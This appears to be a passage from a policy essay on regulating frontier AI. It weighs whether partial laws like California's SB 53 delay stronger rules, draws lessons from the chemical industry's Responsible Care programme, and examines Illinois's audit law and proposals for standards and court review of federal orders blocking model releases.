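According to the essay, half measures may mislead the public by "giving the impression that our rules are sufficient" while failing to protect people. It cites the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman, who argues that layers of procedure can create a bare appearance of legality even if the people affected have no remedy. This explains how people could be misled, but a survey or an experiment would be needed to show that AI laws have had this effect.

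One item on Ananny and Crawford's list supports the opposite conclusion. They found little empirical evidence that transparency makes people trust organisations, and a published framework can't mislead many people if it hardly affects their trust. Governor Gavin Newsom didn't oversell SB 53, since ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) reports him saying that it "does a little, not enough". But people can trust voluntary promises more than the wording justifies, as some of Anthropic's critics discovered when the company withdrew its promise to pause.

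A partial law can also make the activity it regulates seem more acceptable. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of Maryland's law on police use of facial recognition. Even if its limits are good, the law treats the practice as legitimate, while Hartzog and Evan Selinger think face surveillance is too dangerous to use at all. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't build more powerful AI models could likewise object that SB 53 makes building them seem more acceptable.

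Partial measures make stronger law less likely. The essay says that ethics codes "can even delay eventual rules", because a company or legislature can point to them as progress. It quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who observed in 2021 that companies and governments had published many AI principles while the law had barely changed. It also lists many 2024 bills to set up AI task forces and commissions, and says such bodies rarely lead to substantive legislation.

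However, industry opposition could explain both the many principles and the lack of laws, even if the principles delayed nothing. The essay also includes a counterexample, in which a Connecticut working group helped produce a bill on high-risk AI that the state Senate passed in April 2024. Hartzog and colleagues regard this as an exception.

Even if a partial law does delay a stronger one, it may still be worth having. Suppose that it prevents *a* units of harm a year and the stronger law would prevent *b*. Without the partial law, the stronger law would arrive in *T* years, and the partial law delays it by *d* years. The partial law then does more good than harm if

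a(T + d) > bd, or equivalently d < aT/(b − a).

If the partial law prevents 4 units of harm a year and the full law, which is five years away, would prevent 20, the partial law is worth having unless it delays the full law by more than 15 months. If the full law is about to pass, a much shorter delay would outweigh the partial law's benefit. Critics and supporters of half measures could therefore agree on how much each law achieves but disagree about whether to pass the partial one, because they expect different delays.

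### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on industry self-regulation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 its main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, partly to improve safety and environmental performance and partly to restore public confidence.

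*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, examined what the chemical industry's Responsible Care program achieved. Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning its production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled any member for falling short.

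King and Lenox could check the results because federal law made plants report their toxic releases. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each plant they calculated

E = Σ w × e,

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is a weight for how toxic it is. They set the weight at one divided by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect for a plant of its size and type.

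Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. This difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore found no evidence that the programme helped its members improve, and only weak evidence that it did harm. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, after allowing for which companies chose to join.

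The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, and it improved faster after Responsible Care began. Members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public scrutiny towards companies outside it. They also caution that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

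King and Lenox explain the disappointing results in terms of legitimacy. Membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so outsiders can't identify the worst ones and a careless company gains respectability without improving its practices. The association could also protect its members' reputation by changing what people thought about pollution instead of reducing it. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that a defender of the programme answered criticism by pointing to its formal recognition at that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development. That recognition evidently did not depend on proof that members polluted less. But King and Lenox's opinion figures stop in 1990, so they can't show whether the programme misled the general public.

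The same history also shows that disclosure can expose a weakness in self-regulation and lead an industry to address it. The smoke screen works only while outsiders can't measure what individual companies do, and the federal reporting law let two academics measure it. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited the academics' research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The industry responded by adding the outside verification that critics said was missing. The programme had a security scheme with outside verification by 2002, and from 2005 it required every member to obtain outside certification.

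### Did outside certification help?

The new certification requirement had no clear effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification made no statistically discernible difference to emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

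A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that certification had no effect, and serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement could go unnoticed. Still, there is little evidence that certification reduced emissions or accidents. One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without requiring it to pollute less. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors measured pollution against legal limits, and the board could close the worst plants. Illinois auditors will more closely resemble the chemical industry's certifiers if developers describe procedures in their frameworks but promise few results.

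Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

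Self-regulation therefore seems to work worst for the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that it can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their result also suggests that officials should be careful with threats, because a company that makes a commitment to escape a penalty, rather than voluntarily, may do only enough to satisfy the regulator.

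In the Tuck article, King takes a somewhat different view of threats, saying that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. Both findings can be right, because the possibility of regulation gives a whole industry a reason to make its programme work, while a threat directed at one company may produce a promise that the company doesn't intend to keep. Both also support close observation by outsiders. For frontier AI, this would mean officials who regularly inspect developers, including those that nobody has accused of anything.

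### The case for starting with part of a regime

Supporters of gradual legislation accept that the first law will be incomplete. In their view, disclosure and verification produce the evidence and institutions that lawmakers need to write better rules later.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in 2024, made this case before SB 53 passed. It recommended "evidence-generating" policies because the science of AI evaluation was still immature. Companies would publish information about their models, outside evaluators would have legal protection, whistleblowers could speak safely, and an incident reporting system would record what went wrong. The report says its principles "form a package", so no one can fairly cite it in support of disclosure alone.

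It also warns that early choices are hard to reverse, citing the development of the internet. This is a reason to start early, before companies settle into unsafe habits, but the first law can create habits too. If developers spend years complying with a law that has no auditors, they may build record-keeping systems that outsiders can't easily check, and then resist paying to change them.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53 as a blueprint for this kind of policy. A year later, Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, argued that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last, and recommends better reporting of serious incidents and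 rules on AI that could fully automate AI research.

This strategy works only if the first law produces useful evidence and someone can act on it. SB 53 is weak on both. ARI points out that it has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much of the evidence will therefore be whatever companies choose to reveal. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that lawmakers removed a provision letting the attorney general make rules. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature, so each improvement needs another vote, before which companies can again lobby for a weaker law.

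A first law can also build expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Experts also move to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the Carnegie report and was one of the three leaders of the California report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the Carnegie report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses these moves, and they don't show that its arguments are wrong. But a regime that already lets companies design their own safety practices could lose more legitimacy if the public suspects that the regime's designers are too close to those companies.

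### Does Illinois support the gradual case?

Illinois enacted its law a little over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. The law borrows most of California's definitions and adds the outside audits that California had dropped. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 inspired both the Illinois law and New York's. This counts against the strongest version of the half-measures argument, since a partial law in one state did not prevent a more complete one in another.

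The Illinois audit law is weaker support for the claim that SB 53 produced evidence which led to better rules. SB 53 had been in force for only six months when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the audit law, and California's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. Audits had also been proposed before SB 53 took effect. When the California report came out in June 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills to require yearly outside audits. SB 53 may have given Illinois useful wording and shown that a governor would sign such a law, but Illinois had not yet learned much from it about how developers behave.

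New York moved in the opposite direction when it dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and copied much of SB 53. Without SB 53, Governor Kathy Hochul could not have argued for a benchmark shared with California, and would have needed another text to copy. California's partial law therefore probably made a stronger one less likely in New York, as Hartzog and colleagues would predict, although the companies that opposed the ban might have defeated it anyway.

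A better test is whether California revisits its own law. Newsom's order for new AI safety regulations and the attorney general's bill to slow AI development are early signs that it will. But both came after the attack on Hugging Face, which became public without a report under SB 53. If California now strengthens its rules, the attack may be a bigger reason than the evidence SB 53 was meant to generate.

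### Blocking models without published criteria

The federal government may have the opposite problem, a strong power with few of the other components. According to ARI's blueprint for federal law, the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Mowshowitz's account of the improvised action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model supports the claim that officials have acted without clear rules, but one case doesn't establish that they do so "regularly". ARI is also campaigning for a federal law, so it has an interest in portraying the current arrangement as arbitrary.

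If the claim is right, the policy may still have prevented harm. Officials with access to a model could have good reasons for stopping it, including some they can't safely publish. The decisions also have some input legitimacy because the president is elected. But without criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. If the government holds back one company's model and lets a rival release a comparable one, the reason could be a safety difference, a political dispute or a mistake.

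Unexplained decisions can also make a regime less effective. A developer that doesn't know what will get its model blocked can't design the model to be acceptable. It may also become reluctant to show officials worrying test results, because it can't predict what they will do with them. Officials rely on evaluations to decide which models to block, so blocking unpredictably could leave them with less information for later decisions.

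The first of ARI's two proposed remedies is a set of published minimum standards. The regulator would review them periodically but could never lower the level of protection they provide. Each developer's framework would have to state the conditions under which the developer will stop developing or using a model. A company could then predict most interventions, and the public could compare the government's decision with the standard.

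The second is court review of emergency orders, which would address dangers that the standards didn't anticipate. Only senior officials named in the law could issue an order, acting on technical advice. It would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a quick review, but would lapse if the court took too long. The court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

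On court review, ARI's plan falls between the FRONTIER Act, under which review could come weeks after an order, and Anthropic's draft, which would require review first. ARI would let officials act before a disaster but require them to justify their actions to a judge within days. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, giving elected representatives another chance to decide whether officials had used the power well.

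The two remedies work better together. A court can check whether an official followed the law, but if the law sets no standard for when a model is too dangerous, the judge has little to measure the order against and may defer to the government. Without court review, officials could ignore the standards, and a developer would have no quick way to object.

Publishing everything would create risks of its own. A detailed account of why a model failed a biology test could help someone make a pathogen, and developers who knew a test's questions could train a model to pass it. The government could instead publish the standard and the general reason for each order, and show the sensitive evidence only to the court and the developer. The public would still have to trust the judge's assessment of evidence it couldn't see, but it would no longer have to rely only on the official who gave the order.
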